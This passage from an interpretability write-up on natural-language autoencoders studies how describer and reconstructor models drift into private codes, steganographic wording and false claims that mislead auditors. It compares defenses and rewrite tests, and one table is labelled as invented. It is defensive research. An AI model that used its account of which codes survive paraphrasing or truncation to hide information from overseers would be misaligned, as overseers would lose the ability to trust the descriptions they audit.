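The penalty compares probabilities, so it favors true statements only to the extent that the reference model assigns them higher probability than false ones. For example, Bazzani and Mossing's describer wrote "Berkeley" where the passage had "Cornell". A reference model that never sees the activation would assign nearly the same probability to both versions, since either university is plausible.

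A reference model conditioned on the activation can even favor the wrong name. Suppose the warm-started describer, given that activation, would write the wrong name, "Berkeley", 4% of the time and the correct name, "Cornell", 1% of the time. Always writing "Berkeley" then incurs a penalty of 3.2 nats, while always writing "Cornell" incurs 4.6. If the reconstructor has learned to treat "Berkeley" as a sign of announcements like this one, both the reward and the penalty favor "Berkeley", and raising $\beta$ makes the correct name harder to learn.

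Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, trained a describer and reconstructor for Qwen3-1.7B with a penalty of 0.01 to study the model's mathematical reasoning. In one case, the model had just identified a contradiction between its area of 624 and the 288 given in the problem. The describer correctly reported a contradiction, but supported this with a quoted sentence that appears nowhere in the model's reasoning. The invented sentence was close in meaning to the real text, so a reader would have understood the situation correctly but been misled about the model's exact words. Nothing in the sentence's style would have triggered the penalty.

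### Settings and breakdowns in open replications

Most people who have rebuilt NLAs for open models chose $\beta$ = 0.01, including Vitenko and the Hugging Face users ceselder (*Gemma-4-26B-A4B NLA* and *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*) and anicka (*nla-qwen3-4b-universal-av-grpo*). The online demonstration *NLA v3*, built on Qwen2.5-7B, used 0.03. AlexWortega's *Qwen3-1.7B Natural Language Autoencoder* used the highest value, 0.05.

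| Pair | Reference | $\beta$ | Reward | Before joint training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitenko, Qwen3-1.7B | Warm-started describer | 0.01 | Negative log error | FVE 0.50 | FVE 0.63 |
| ceselder, Gemma-4-26B | Warm-started describer | 0.01 | Not stated | FVE 0.33 | FVE 0.51–0.55 |
| ceselder, Qwen3.6-27B | Not stated | 0.01 | Negative error, with a length penalty | FVE 0.53 | FVE about 0.78 |
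| anicka, Qwen3-4B | Original model without the added weights | 0.01 | Cosine similarity times a measure of specificity | Cosine 0.39 | Cosine 0.51 |
| AlexWortega, Qwen3-1.7B | Not stated | 0.05 | Negative log error | FVE 0.35 | FVE 0.40, collapsed |
| AlexWortega, Qwen3-1.7B | Not stated | 0.05 | Half negative log error, half contrastive | FVE 0.35 | FVE 0.38 |

The figures for the Gemma pair come from only 20 held-out prompts and have an uncertainty of about 5 points. The settings for Qwen3.6-27B come from a part of the model card that ceselder labels as written by Claude. Equal values of $\beta$ don't mean equally strong penalties, because the rewards have different scales. The popularity of 0.01 is weak evidence that it is a good setting, because people copied it after it worked well enough.

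AlexWortega reports the clearest breakdown, in which a describer trained with the negative log error as its only reward collapsed into fixed templates with openings such as "Immediate semantic expectations". FVE still rose. A KL penalty allows this kind of monotony because, if the warm-started describer already used an opening fairly often, using it every time adds little to the penalty.

AlexWortega's explanation is that the reconstructor memorized the template. This explanation is incomplete, because identical texts would produce identical reconstructions and an FVE of at most zero. Some words inside the template must still have varied with the activation.

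The mixed reward in the last row also favors reconstructions that are closer to their own activation than to others in the batch. AlexWortega counts the runs with this reward as healthy, but the printed samples are less reassuring. In a faster version of the run, with an FVE of 0.36, all twenty descriptions open with "Syntactic feature" and a remark about the last token. They quote the last word correctly but often get its grammar wrong, calling "it" a possessive pronoun and "the" an indefinite article. The text is fluent and reconstructs fairly well, but the quoted word is the only part a reader can rely on.

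AlexWortega suggests checking for collapse by comparing the reconstructor's FVE on the example descriptions with its FVE on the describer's own text. The difference was 0.05 to 0.11 in the runs counted as healthy and about zero in the collapsed ones. However, the run with the identical openings passed this check, so the check can't replace reading a few dozen descriptions side by side.

Other replications show milder problems. anicka added a penalty for repetition because the describer had fallen into loops after its warm start. In *TinyNLA*, a project on very small models, one of three sampled descriptions of a news passage contains fragments in another language. The describer for Qwen2.5-0.5B also learned to end nearly every description by quoting the current word. Its descriptions closed 43% of the gap between a blind guess and a perfect reconstruction, but most of this apparent success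 was copying, since a summary of the text plus one sentence naming the current word closed 36% to 38%.

Stopping training early is another way to limit drift. For Qwen3.6-27B, FVE rose from 0.530 to 0.657 in the first ten steps and reached 0.756 by step 300. Another 290 steps added only about 0.02. ceselder guesses that the checkpoint at step 300 is the most useful, even though later ones reconstruct better. If codes need many repetitions to form, they are most likely to appear late in training, when the remaining gains in FVE matter least to an auditor.

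### Mixing human examples into joint training

Supervised mixing continues to train the describer on human examples during joint training, which keeps it close to a set of texts rather than to another model, as a KL penalty does. Ryan Lowe and colleagues studied this in 2020 under the name supervised self-play. They tried various schedules for alternating between imitating human messages and rewarding joint success, using a signaling game with symbolic objects and a picture game with natural-language captions. Agents that learned human language before playing together did better than agents that invented a language first and learned the human one afterwards. Training populations of agents instead of a single pair improved the results further.

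The two methods have different effects. Imitation raises the probability of every example, so a describer that wrote only one template would have a large loss on all the examples that don't fit it. Mixing is therefore a natural remedy for AlexWortega's collapse. It would also regularly give the reconstructor descriptions written by an outside model. If the reconstructor kept interpreting "welder" in its ordinary sense in those texts, it would be harder for the word to come to mean eggs.

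The reconstructor might still learn a private code if it could tell the describer's texts from the outside ones by their style. Mixing in outside texts would also keep teaching the describer any faults in them, such as inventing names, throughout the run.

Supervised mixing remains a proposal for activation describers. Chalnev listed it as a next step and warned that the choice of supervised task probably matters a lot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also left interleaving question-and-answer data with joint training to future work.

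### Seeded iterated learning

Yuchen Lu and colleagues proposed a different schedule in 2020, called seeded iterated learning. It starts with a student that has learned human language. In each round, a copy of the student becomes the teacher. The teacher trains for a while on the joint task and then writes a set of messages, which the student learns to imitate. The next round starts from the updated student. The idea comes from theories of how languages evolve, in which each generation learns from a limited sample of the previous generation's speech and tends to keep regular patterns and lose idiosyncratic ones.

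Lu and colleagues tested the method in a simple signaling game and in the French-English-German translation game that Lee and colleagues had introduced. In both, it reduced language drift and improved task success compared with their baselines. In a follow-up the same year, they found that supervised self-play could collapse late in training, and that agents trained with seeded iterated learning gave lower probability to real human text. Combining the two methods reduced both problems.

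For an NLA, the student would be the describer, which would periodically learn from the descriptions of a more heavily trained copy. Neither Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nor the open replications in the table report trying this. The method should remove conventions that appear too rarely for the student to learn. It is less promising against a frequent bias, such as "hound" for positive values, because imitation reproduces frequencies well. Subliminal learning also works through imitation, which is another reason for caution.

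### Paraphrasing before the reconstructor reads

A more direct approach is to have an outside model paraphrase each description and give the reconstructor only the paraphrase, both when it is trained and when it scores the describer. Reinforcement learning needs no gradient through the paraphraser, so the rest of the training step stays the same. If the paraphraser replaces "hound" with "dog" at random, the describer gets no reward for choosing one word over the other and can't develop a code based on that choice.

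Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt tested paraphrasing in 2023 as a defense against language models that hide reasoning in their text. They first showed that models can learn to encode intermediate steps in ways readers would not understand. Under the right conditions, paraphrasing limited even the best encoding schemes they built to 3 bits per kilobyte of text. A 500-token description is about two kilobytes, so the same limit would allow about 6 bits. Six bits is worth about half a percentage point of FVE, by the earlier estimate for the Gemma pair.

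The figure may not carry over to joint training, where the describer could learn over millions of attempts which features a particular paraphraser leaves unchanged. The order of the snippets is an obvious candidate, so the training code should shuffle them as well. Quotations are harder to handle. Rewriting them loses the exact last word, which legitimately accounts for much of the reconstruction, but leaving them unchanged lets the describer invent quotations that work as code. A faithful paraphrase also preserves any false claim that the describer and reconstructor use as code.

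The computation required is probably one reason for not using the method. Vitenko's fairly small run sampled about 3.1 million descriptions, and each would have needed its own rewrite. Paraphrasing only a random fraction would take less computation, but the describer would still be rewarded for using the code in the rest.

Researchers have paraphrased finished NLA descriptions as a test, but neither Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nor these replications report doing so during training. *NLA v3* comes closest by cutting descriptions at a random length between 1 and 120 tokens during training, which taught the describer to put the most important lines first. Random cuts should discourage any code that needs the whole text, but they also make the opening words more valuable, and a code in those words would survive almost every cut.

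## Choosing what scores the description and what it rewards

A private code can form only if the reconstructor learns it. In the toy case, "hound" gains a meaning only because the reconstructor picks up a slight bias in how often the describer uses the word. In most NLAs, the reconstructor keeps learning throughout training. *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, for example, trains both models on the same cosine distance between the original and rebuilt activations. A trainer can instead freeze the model that scores the descriptions, use a scorer from outside the pair, or change what the scorer rewards.

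### Freezing the reconstructor

Suppose the reconstructor stops learning after the warm start, and it predicts 0 for the hidden component whether it reads "hound" or "dog". The describer then gets the same reward for either word, so the code can't start.

The result is different if the example descriptions already contained the toy case's initial bias, because the reconstructor then starts joint training with slightly different guesses for the two words. The describer gets the highest reward by always writing "hound" for positive values and "dog" for negative ones, which lowers the average error on the component from 0.9975 to 0.88. The error can't fall to zero because the guesses never change, though it could if the reconstructor kept learning.

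Freezing therefore limits a code to associations the reconstructor already has, but the describer can still exaggerate them. Something similar happened in the picture game of Lazaridou and colleagues, where a fixed listener supplied the reward and still interpreted the trained speaker's messages more accurately than people did. Freezing also reduces reconstruction quality, because a reconstructor trained only on the warm-start texts can't learn to use more specific descriptions when the describer starts to write them.

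### A reconstructor from outside the pair

An independent reconstructor learns to read descriptions without training on any that the pair produced. Dingeto used one to examine the five synthetic pairs that had come to rely on false wording. In one of the synthetic worlds, each story has a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The training code records the activation after the target model reads the first three details and before it reaches the last two.

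In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The describer put her at a market with a mirror and added that she goes on to paint. The reconstruction scored 0.94 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing "market", "mirror" or "paint" with another word of the same type lowered the score by 0.10 to 0.14. Replacing "Mia", the only correct detail of the four, lowered it by 0.01.

Such words mostly had little effect on the independent reconstructor. For the details that carried a code, changing the word noticeably affected the pair's own reconstructor in 53% to 89% of cases and the independent one in 8% to 23%. True details that affected the pair's reconstructor still affected the independent one, so the gap wasn't simply due to the independent one being worse at using descriptions. The pattern held when the independent reconstructor was trained on sentences that phrased and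 ordered the details differently.

Dingeto used this reconstructor to audit finished pairs, but it could also supply the reward. The false words would then have earned very little, and a synonym with a meaning known only to the pair would earn nothing. This should block false claims that work by convention and most loaded wording. It would block garbled text only if the independent reconstructor had no exploitable reactions to strange strings, which is not a safe assumption for a neural network. The trainer would also have to train another model and accept a lower score. In Dingeto's standard runs, reconstruction was 0.17 to 0.38 lower under the independent reconstructor, though the private code accounted for some of that difference.

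### Letting the target model score the text

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, removed the reconstructor altogether. They trained a Maximally-Activating Example Metamodel (MAEM), a copy of the target model that receives an activation and writes a passage meant to put the target model into the same state. The original target model, with its weights frozen, reads the passage and supplies the score:

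$$s(v,x)=\max_t\,\cos\big(v,\,h_t(x)\big)$$

Here $v$ is the activation the MAEM received and $h_t(x)$ is the target model's activation at token $t$ of the passage $x$. The score is high if any token of the passage produces an activation similar to $v$. During training, only the last 16 tokens counted.

The MAEM for Qwen3.6-27B learned from 8 million pairs of vectors and texts, and then had 300 steps of reinforcement learning on this score, with a small length penalty and no KL penalty. In one test, the activation came from a passage about solar energy that stopped at "the productive future R&D". The MAEM wrote about the cost of solar electricity and ended with "the promising future R&D efforts".

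De Schamphelaere and colleagues compared it with ceselder's NLA for the same model, which has an FVE of about 0.75. The table gives the main results. For every row except the first, a language model judged the texts or a program searched them for the right word.

| Test | MAEM | NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the original activation when the target model reads the text | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Identifying the concept behind a steering vector | 95.8% | 92.8% |
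| Identifying the persona behind a steering vector | 83.7% | 85.7% |
| Naming the unstated subject of a short passage | 28.4% | 48.0% |
| Naming the unstated step in a factual question | 50.0% | 81.5% |
| Naming a topic the model was told to focus on or merely saw mentioned | 40.5% | 38.1% |

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to push its output toward some concept. The two methods identify steering vectors about equally well. The first row is weak evidence of usefulness because it measures the MAEM's training objective, and nobody trained the NLA to write text that recreates an activation.

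The rows on unstated subjects and steps are closest to what an auditor wants to know, and the NLA did much better on them. Its texts were about four times as long, but even when cut to 64 tokens, they named the subject in 45.1% of cases and the missing step in 67.4%. At least on these tasks, removing the adaptable reconstructor also lost useful information.

### What an example leaves out

Readers of an example have to work out which property matters, whereas a description can state it. When the vector represented structured lists, all 64 of the MAEM's texts were lists, but their items were political and the judge took politics to be the subject. Examples also contain invented details. For a question whose unstated step was Brazil, the MAEM wrote about Jamaica in seven of eight attempts, while the NLA named Brazil every time.

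De Schamphelaere and colleagues argue that anyone can check an example by running it through the target model. This verifies that the passage produces a similar activation, but not that its most interesting word is right. One question asked for the capital of the largest island nation. The MAEM correctly filled in Indonesia in seven of eight texts, while the NLA guessed Australia or New Zealand. The similarity was highest at the closing word "at" and close to zero at "Indonesia". The activation at "at" may well depend on the country named earlier. Changing the country and scoring the text again could test this.

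Another experiment shows more clearly that a low score doesn't prove an example is wrong. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained small changes into the target model that made it produce certain words after a trigger, then gave the MAEM the direction that each change writes into the activations. When the triggers were ordinary words, 85% of the MAEM's texts named the hidden content. But the closest of 16 texts for each direction had an average similarity of only 0.066, about what a search of ordinary text finds for a random direction.

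Another drawback is that the MAEM failed to activate about 11% of 512 directions from a sparse autoencoder, even with eight attempts. It did worst on directions that mark a position in a structure such as a list or table. Training it on such failures made it worse overall.

The method rules out any convention that depends on a partner learning it. The MAEM could not make "welders" mean eggs unless the target model already connected them. Garbled text is still possible in principle. De Schamphelaere and colleagues also ran GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string token by token against the same frozen model, and its results were about as improbable as random tokens. The MAEM's texts remained fluent, and an unrelated model assigned them slightly higher probability than real passages, but nobody has tested how long that fluency would last with more training. A limited kind of loaded wording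 is also possible, because the target model may respond to punctuation or rhythm that a human reader would overlook.

### Rewarding more than the average activation

Lek and colleagues propose Flow-NLA, which keeps the reconstructor but gives it a different task. It addresses the problem in their four-direction example, where the standard reward, which they call point reconstruction, gave "horizontal" no credit because the word left the average activation unchanged.

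In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to recover the original. Suppose the activation is one of four directions (right, left, up or down). The true one is right, or (1, 0), and noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 in each coordinate turns it into (0.55, 0.5). Without a description, the probability is about 51% for right and 44% for up. The best guess is the weighted average of all four directions, roughly (0.48, 0.41), which has a squared error of 0.44. If the description is "horizontal", up and down are ruled out and right becomes 95% likely. The best guess is then (0.91, 0), and the error falls to 0.01.

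The noise matters because it leaves a partial clue. The noisy copy suggests that the activation is not left, and the description excludes up and down. With no noise, the reconstructor wouldn't need the description, and with nothing but noise the task would be point reconstruction again. The reward therefore adds up the errors over many noise levels:

$$R(h,z)=-\frac12\int_{-8}^{8}\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon-\hat\epsilon(\lambda,z)\big\rVert^2\,d\lambda$$

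Here $\epsilon$ is the noise, $\hat\epsilon$ is the reconstructor's estimate of it, and $\lambda$ is the log signal-to-noise ratio. Estimating the noise amounts to estimating the activation, since subtracting one from the noisy copy gives the other. With an ideal reconstructor, the average gain from reading descriptions almost exactly equals the information they carry about the activation. The word "horizontal" halves the possibilities, so its gain is about ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

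The arbitrary "hound", which meant right or up in that example, also halves the possibilities and earns about 0.69. Flow-NLA thus rewards the arbitrary word and the true but partial one equally, which removes the advantage the arbitrary word had. A choice of synonym that reveals an extra bit still earns a reward. Flow-NLA doesn't block any of the three forms of private code in principle, although the describer has less incentive to invent a precise detail when a vaguer true statement earns as much.

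Lek and colleagues tested the method on three models. A separate language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, read each description and answered questions about the source passage. It also predicted whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. With other prompts, it checked each description's claims against the passage and counted writing defects such as contradictions, filler and unfinished sentences.

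| Target model | Reward | Questions about the passage | Predicting the response | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Point reconstruction | 79.7% | 74.9 | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 72.9 | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Point reconstruction | 84.2% | 82.4 | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 84.8 | 60.8% | 0.89 |
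| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Point reconstruction | 77.5% | 73.6 | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 69.6 | 72.8% | 0.75 |

The descriptions were about as useful for questions about the passage and had fewer faults on all three models, but predictions of the target model's response got worse on two of them, by 2 and 4 points. Accuracy improved mostly because Flow-NLA prevented the usual decline during training. Unsupported claims became more common under point reconstruction, but with Flow-NLA they stayed near or below their level after the warm start. That level was already high, and 61% to 73% of claims were still unsupported at the end.

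The reconstructor in Flow-NLA still trains jointly with the describer. Over the first 200 updates on Qwen, its score improved by 38.8 units on the describer's latest texts but by only 5.7 on texts from the start of training. A private code could explain some of that gap, but a reconstructor would also have to adapt to descriptions that had only become more specific. A frozen reconstructor also scored the later descriptions higher, at 0.466 against 0.332, so some of the progress did not depend on the reconstructor adapting.

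Lek and colleagues also scored the descriptions with a running average of the reconstructor's recent weights, instead of the current weights used in the standard recipe. Averaging makes the rewards follow new conventions more slowly. This could partly explain the cleaner writing, and a run with point reconstruction and averaged weights would show how much the averaging contributes.

### Adding a reward for true statements

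A more direct remedy is to reward the describer for being right. One fix proposed on LessWrong adds to the reward the fraction of names, numbers and quotations in a description that appear in the source text. Over 800 further training steps on a pair for Qwen3.6-27B, that fraction rose from 0.124 to 0.417, while FVE went from 0.413 to 0.419. Evidently, so many false names weren't necessary for reconstruction. But these figures only compare the pair before and after the extra training, so they don't show how much FVE would have risen without the new term.

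This reward discourages false claims only when they contain a name, number or quotation. The describer can earn it by copying the passage. It also doesn't discourage loaded wording, since a describer that mentions only real names can still signal through their order or through which ones it mentions.

Bazzani and Mossing used a language model as the judge, which can assess whole statements. Claude Opus 4.8 received the source text, four continuations that the target model might write, and a group of eight descriptions in shuffled order. It gave each description an accuracy score $s$ from 1 to 9. Training added $0.0213\,(s-5)/4$ to the reconstruction reward. They chose the weight of 0.0213 so that accuracy accounted for about half of the differences in reward.

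When they penalized false claims throughout training, the describer became vague. For the Korean language program's announcement, it stopped naming the wrong universities and instead described an "academic event or presentation announcement" with a "likely university setting", which is accurate but of little use. They therefore trained for 500 ordinary iterations and used the judge only in a final 50. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate and raised vagueness only from 3.2 to 3.6 by the judge's rating. The final 50 iterations required about 12,800 calls to the judge, a tenth of what using it for the full 500 would have needed.

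The judge is separate from the pair and never learns its habits, so it penalizes a false claim about eggs even if the reconstructor can decode it. Its instructions also tell it to give garbled text a low score. It doesn't penalize loaded wording, because two true sentences with different emphasis receive the same score. A more serious gap is that claims about the model's inner state neither raise nor lower the score, because they can't be checked against a passage. A code could therefore shift into these claims, which are the ones auditors most want to read.

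The judge also made the describer less sensitive to steering, the only clear loss among the other evaluations. When researchers inject a concept into the activations of an unrelated text, a good description should mention that concept. The loss may have occurred because training the describer to agree with the text encourages it to leave the concept out. This side effect would be worrying in an audit, where the interesting content is often missing from the text.

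Rewarding descriptions for their effect on the reconstruction works less well. Dingeto tried this on a released Qwen pair, rewarding the describer when changing a clause made the reconstruction worse. The reward rose, but an independent check showed no increase in the number of claims that the reconstruction depended on. The describer had mostly merged and rearranged sentences. Such a reward would be a poor defense against codes even if it worked, because a false word that the reconstructor decodes by convention also has a large effect on the reconstruction.

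Choosing the best of several finished descriptions doesn't help much either. When Dingeto had a judge pick the most truthful of five, the share of false claims fell only from 74.7% to 68.8%, because accurate descriptions were too rare among the samples.

### Giving the describer more to work with

The describer may make some false statements because it lacks the information to make true ones. Bazzani and Mossing gave the describer activations from 28 layers of Qwen3-8B, plus a learned summary of earlier positions, while the reconstructor still rebuilt only layer 24. Together, the extra input and the late accuracy reward improved results on most of their evaluations, but not on guessing a blogger's age or whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

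These inputs don't block any form of private code, since the reconstructor still learns whatever helps it reconstruct the activations. Copying increased sharply in one version, where the describer received activations from 12 consecutive positions. Its longest verbatim quotation averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the baseline. A reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of the source text reached an FVE of 0.64, against about 0.8 for this version's describer and reconstructor, so quotation alone could account for much of their score. The pair still did about as well as the baseline on most evaluations.

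Another version trained on activations averaged over up to 256 tokens, so that one description could cover a longer stretch of a transcript. This made descriptions of long stretches more informative, but it again kept the same reward and still trained the reconstructor alongside the describer.

Bazzani and Mossing also found that two abilities declined after the first 100 iterations even as reconstruction improved: naming a method the model could have used on a math problem and revealing when a book was written. Such details may improve reconstruction too little to be included in a short description. A reward based on the target model's behavior could preserve them. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) trains a system of this kind, which compresses activations into a short list of concepts and uses the list to predict what the model will do.

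Limiting descriptions to a fixed list of concepts prevents garbled text and leaves little room for clever phrasing. But training still rewards the describer and the reconstructor for the same success, so the selection of concepts could become a code, as the choice of a pixel did in the L2X experiments.

### Training the target model to hold readable information

Dingeto argues for changing the target model instead of the pair that reads it. The method, called RECAP, attaches small linear classifiers to one layer while the target model trains. Each has to recover a chosen fact from the activation, such as the place in a story. The target model minimizes

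$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{language}}+w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifiers}}$$

where $w$ sets how much the classifiers matter. This gives the target model a reason to keep the chosen facts in a form that a simple probe can read. The classifiers learn from the true facts, which is important. When Dingeto instead trained a target model to bring its activations closer to their own reconstructions, the model discarded whatever the reconstruction had missed, and new probes could no longer find it.

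In the synthetic worlds, RECAP removed the codes in all five runs. New pairs trained on these target models stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the independent reconstructor relied on the same words as the pair's own reconstructor. For the story about Mia, the describer now wrote "forest" and "compass", and changing either word lowered the score by over 0.3. In the earlier pair, a false word had added only about 0.1 to the score. The true words probably raised the score so much that a code was unlikely to replace them. This can't be the whole explanation, because protecting just one of the three facts also prevented codes for the other two. Dingeto tested that with only one random seed and did not identify the cause.

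The result was weaker on Pythia-160M, a small model pretrained on real text. Dingeto protected 64 common words, so that a probe could tell which of them had appeared in the last 64 tokens. With RECAP, 44% of the words the describer named were correct, compared with 6% without it. But changing a word affected the reconstruction in 78% of cases, so the reconstructor still relied on many false words. RECAP narrowed the gap between the share of words the reconstructor relied on and the share that were true from 42 to 33 percentage points. Other changes to the reconstructor, including making it larger and adding a direct reward for truth, did not make the describer's statements more accurate.

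The probe was more reliable than the description. Given one true and one false claim about the protected words, a new probe on the RECAP model ranked the true one higher 96.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% on the ordinary model. Dingeto then inserted false words chosen to lower the reconstruction score the least. The probe on the RECAP model still ranked true claims above these 95.2% of the time, while on the ordinary model it did no better than chance. RECAP gave no advantage for words it had not protected.

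RECAP therefore works against false claims about facts chosen in advance, which removes part of the reason for using free text. It does nothing about loaded wording or garbled text, and the synthetic descriptions came from fixed templates where neither could easily appear. Protecting 64 words raised Pythia's prediction loss by about 0.01 nats per token, which is within the noise. Protecting 512 raised it by 0.14 to 0.20, equivalent to giving the correct next token a 13% to 18% lower probability on average. Most of the gain in readability disappeared after 250 steps of further training without the classifiers, although applying them at every tenth step preserved most of it. The method can only be used while the target model is still being trained, so it doesn't help an outside auditor who receives the finished weights.

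## Testing by rewriting the descriptions

None of these changes to the scorer or the reward rules out loaded wording, so anyone who trains a pair still has to test for it. The usual test is to reword the descriptions and check whether the reconstructor does as well as before. For example, "A chatty tone, in cooking instructions" and "A recipe, written informally" mean nearly the same thing to an English reader. A reconstructor that relies only on the meaning should do about equally well with both, while one that relies on the order of the two remarks or on the word "chatty" will give a worse reconstruction from the second.

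### The procedure

The trainer sets aside activations that the pair has never trained on, and the describer writes a description $z$ of each. A language model from outside the pair then writes a new version $T(z)$ that keeps every claim. The reconstructor reads both versions with its weights frozen, and the trainer compares the two scores on the same activations:

$$\text{gap} = \text{FVE}(z) - \text{FVE}(T(z))$$

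A gap measured only once is hard to interpret, because even a harmless rewrite usually makes the reconstruction somewhat worse. The trainer should therefore measure the gap after the warm start, before joint training could have created a code, and again at several later checkpoints. A gap that grows during joint training is more worrying than one that was there from the beginning.

The test also needs enough descriptions to detect a small gap in error between the two versions. Suppose the gap has a standard deviation of 0.05, as a fraction of the total variance. The standard error of the average gap is then about 0.006 with 60 descriptions and about 0.0016 with 1,000. By the earlier estimate for the Gemma pair, a code in the order of five snippets would produce a gap of about 0.005, so only the larger sample could detect it.

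### Anthropic's five rewrites

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied five kinds of rewriting to descriptions from their Claude pairs and measured FVE over the course of training.

| Rewrite | What it changes | Effect on FVE |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the bullet points | Order only | Small drop |
| Paraphrasing | Wording | Small drop |
| Translating into French | Every word | Small drop |
| Rewriting for coherence | Wording, and removes claims that contradict each other | Substantial drop |
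| Summarizing in two or three sentences | Wording, and removes most of the detail | Substantial drop |

The gap for the first three rewrites did not widen during training. The gap for the last two may have grown late in training, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not count this as clear evidence of a code, because these rewrites remove information and a loss was expected. They conclude that their pairs show little evidence of steganography.

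This is good evidence against a code that accounts for much of the reconstruction. If most of the gain from joint training had come from the choice of synonyms, paraphrasing would have destroyed most of it. The evidence against small codes is weaker. Shuffling would cause only a small drop even if the pair used every possible order of its snippets as a code. Translation also preserves some differences between synonyms. A careful translator might write "chien de chasse" for "hound" and "chien" for "dog", which a reconstructor that knows French could still tell apart.

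A gap in FVE can also stay constant while the number of bits it represents grows. Under the earlier assumption of 500 equal directions, a gap of 0.03 corresponds to about 17 bits when FVE is 0.36 and about 34 bits when it is 0.70. Trainers should therefore convert the gap to bits, or at least compare it with the unexplained variance.

The coherence rewrite deserves more attention than it has received. Lek and colleagues give an example from Qwen in which the passage says that the singer Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description calls him Kristopher Ellis, then gives his last name as Scott Gellell, then calls him Tracy Ellzell. All three invented names contain "ell", and the last ends in "zell", as Grizzell does. A reconstructor could combine them into a better guess than any one of them would support, though a human reader would conclude that the describer doesn't know the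 name. A coherence rewrite that kept only one name would lose this information, which most readers would miss.

We don't know whether the Claude reconstructors do anything similar. One test would be to delete the same number of claims at random and compare the losses. If removing the contradictory claims hurt reconstruction more than removing others of similar length and specificity, the reconstructor would be using information in the contradictions that a reader would probably miss.

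### The decline in writing quality

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had a model grade the writing in descriptions from successive checkpoints. Quality fell steadily, which matched their own impression of the later descriptions. They were not surprised, because nothing in the reward favors good writing.

Lek and colleagues found the same trend in open models. Their judge was given only the description and had to quote each defect it counted. The pairs that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B had 2.45 and 1.78 defects per description, respectively. In new runs on three models with the standard reward, the count rose by 0.71 to 1.00 after the warm start. An index combining defects and unsupported claims rose with FVE, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. But any two quantities that rise during a run will correlate, so this doesn't show that better reconstruction requires worse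 prose.

Worse prose could be the first sign of a code or simply the result of neglect, and the rewriting test helps to tell which. A paraphraser normally repairs clumsy sentences, so if the clumsiness carried much information, paraphrasing would hurt reconstruction far more late in training than early on. In the Claude pairs it did not, so most of the decline in their prose looks like neglect. The decline still matters because awkward text is harder to read and makes a code harder to spot.

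Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not observe steganography in their runs, but they still think enough optimization would probably produce it, because both models are so expressive. This forecast is based on their judgment about the objective rather than a measured trend, since the gap under paraphrasing was flat. A trainer therefore can't use their results to estimate how much more optimization it would take, so a run that continues well past the tested range needs its own tests.

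### An independent test on a released pair

Denamganaï ran a similar test on a released pair for Qwen2.5-7B, using 60 conversations, and predicted beforehand that it would reveal a private dialect. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not trained with the pair, rewrote the descriptions. Denamganaï measured how far the rewrite moved the reconstruction, as a fraction of the distance to the reconstruction from another conversation's description. A value of 1 would mean that the rewrite moved the reconstruction as far as swapping in the other conversation's description.

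The prediction was wrong. The median rewrite had a value of only 0.021, and the reconstructions matched the right activation out of 40 candidates 91.7% of the time both before and after rewriting. Shuffling all the words had a value of 0.152. Denamganaï takes this to mean that any convention the pair shares is in word order, not word choice. But word order also carries meaning in English, and a person would understand less of a shuffled description too, so the result can be explained without a private convention. Anthropic's shuffle disrupted word order less because it moved whole bullet points.

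The median also makes the damage look smaller than the average does. Reconstructions from the original descriptions were about 22 degrees from the true activation, and light paraphrasing added 1.78 degrees on average. For vectors of length 1, the squared error is $2-2\cos\theta$, so it rises from about 0.146 to 0.170, roughly 17%. If FVE was 0.75 before rewriting, it would be about 0.71 afterwards, a modest loss but one a trainer could easily notice.

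A few rewrites account for much of the damage. In 5% of cases the value exceeded 0.25, even though a judge model had rated the meaning as unchanged, and Denamganaï could not tell from the text which rewrites would fail. With 60 conversations, these are only a handful of cases, and they could come from a code that the pair rarely uses or from a reconstructor that handles certain phrases poorly.

Denamganaï also compared the rewrites with substitutions that the describer had ranked as likely, matching the two for how much of the wording changed. The outside model's rewrites hurt reconstruction more, by 0.073 with a standard error of 0.034. The reconstructor seems to do slightly better with the describer's wording, which could reflect a weak code or just familiarity. The rewriter also derives from Qwen2.5-7B, as the describer and reconstructor do, so it may share some of their associations and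 preserve them in its rewrites.

### An example with three pairs

The figures in this table are invented to show what a trainer might find by paraphrasing descriptions from three pairs, once after the warm start and once at the end of joint training.

| Pair | FVE, original text | FVE, paraphrased text | Gap | Share of the gain that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.36 → 0.70 | 0.34 → 0.67 | 0.02 → 0.03 | 97% |
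| Wording code | 0.36 → 0.74 | 0.34 → 0.52 | 0.02 → 0.22 | 47% |
| Ambiguous | 0.36 → 0.71 | 0.34 → 0.61 | 0.02 → 0.10 | 77% |

The last column is the improvement on paraphrased text divided by the improvement on the original text. For the healthy pair, that is 0.33/0.34, or about 0.97, so the pair keeps nearly all of its gain from joint training when an outsider rewords the descriptions.

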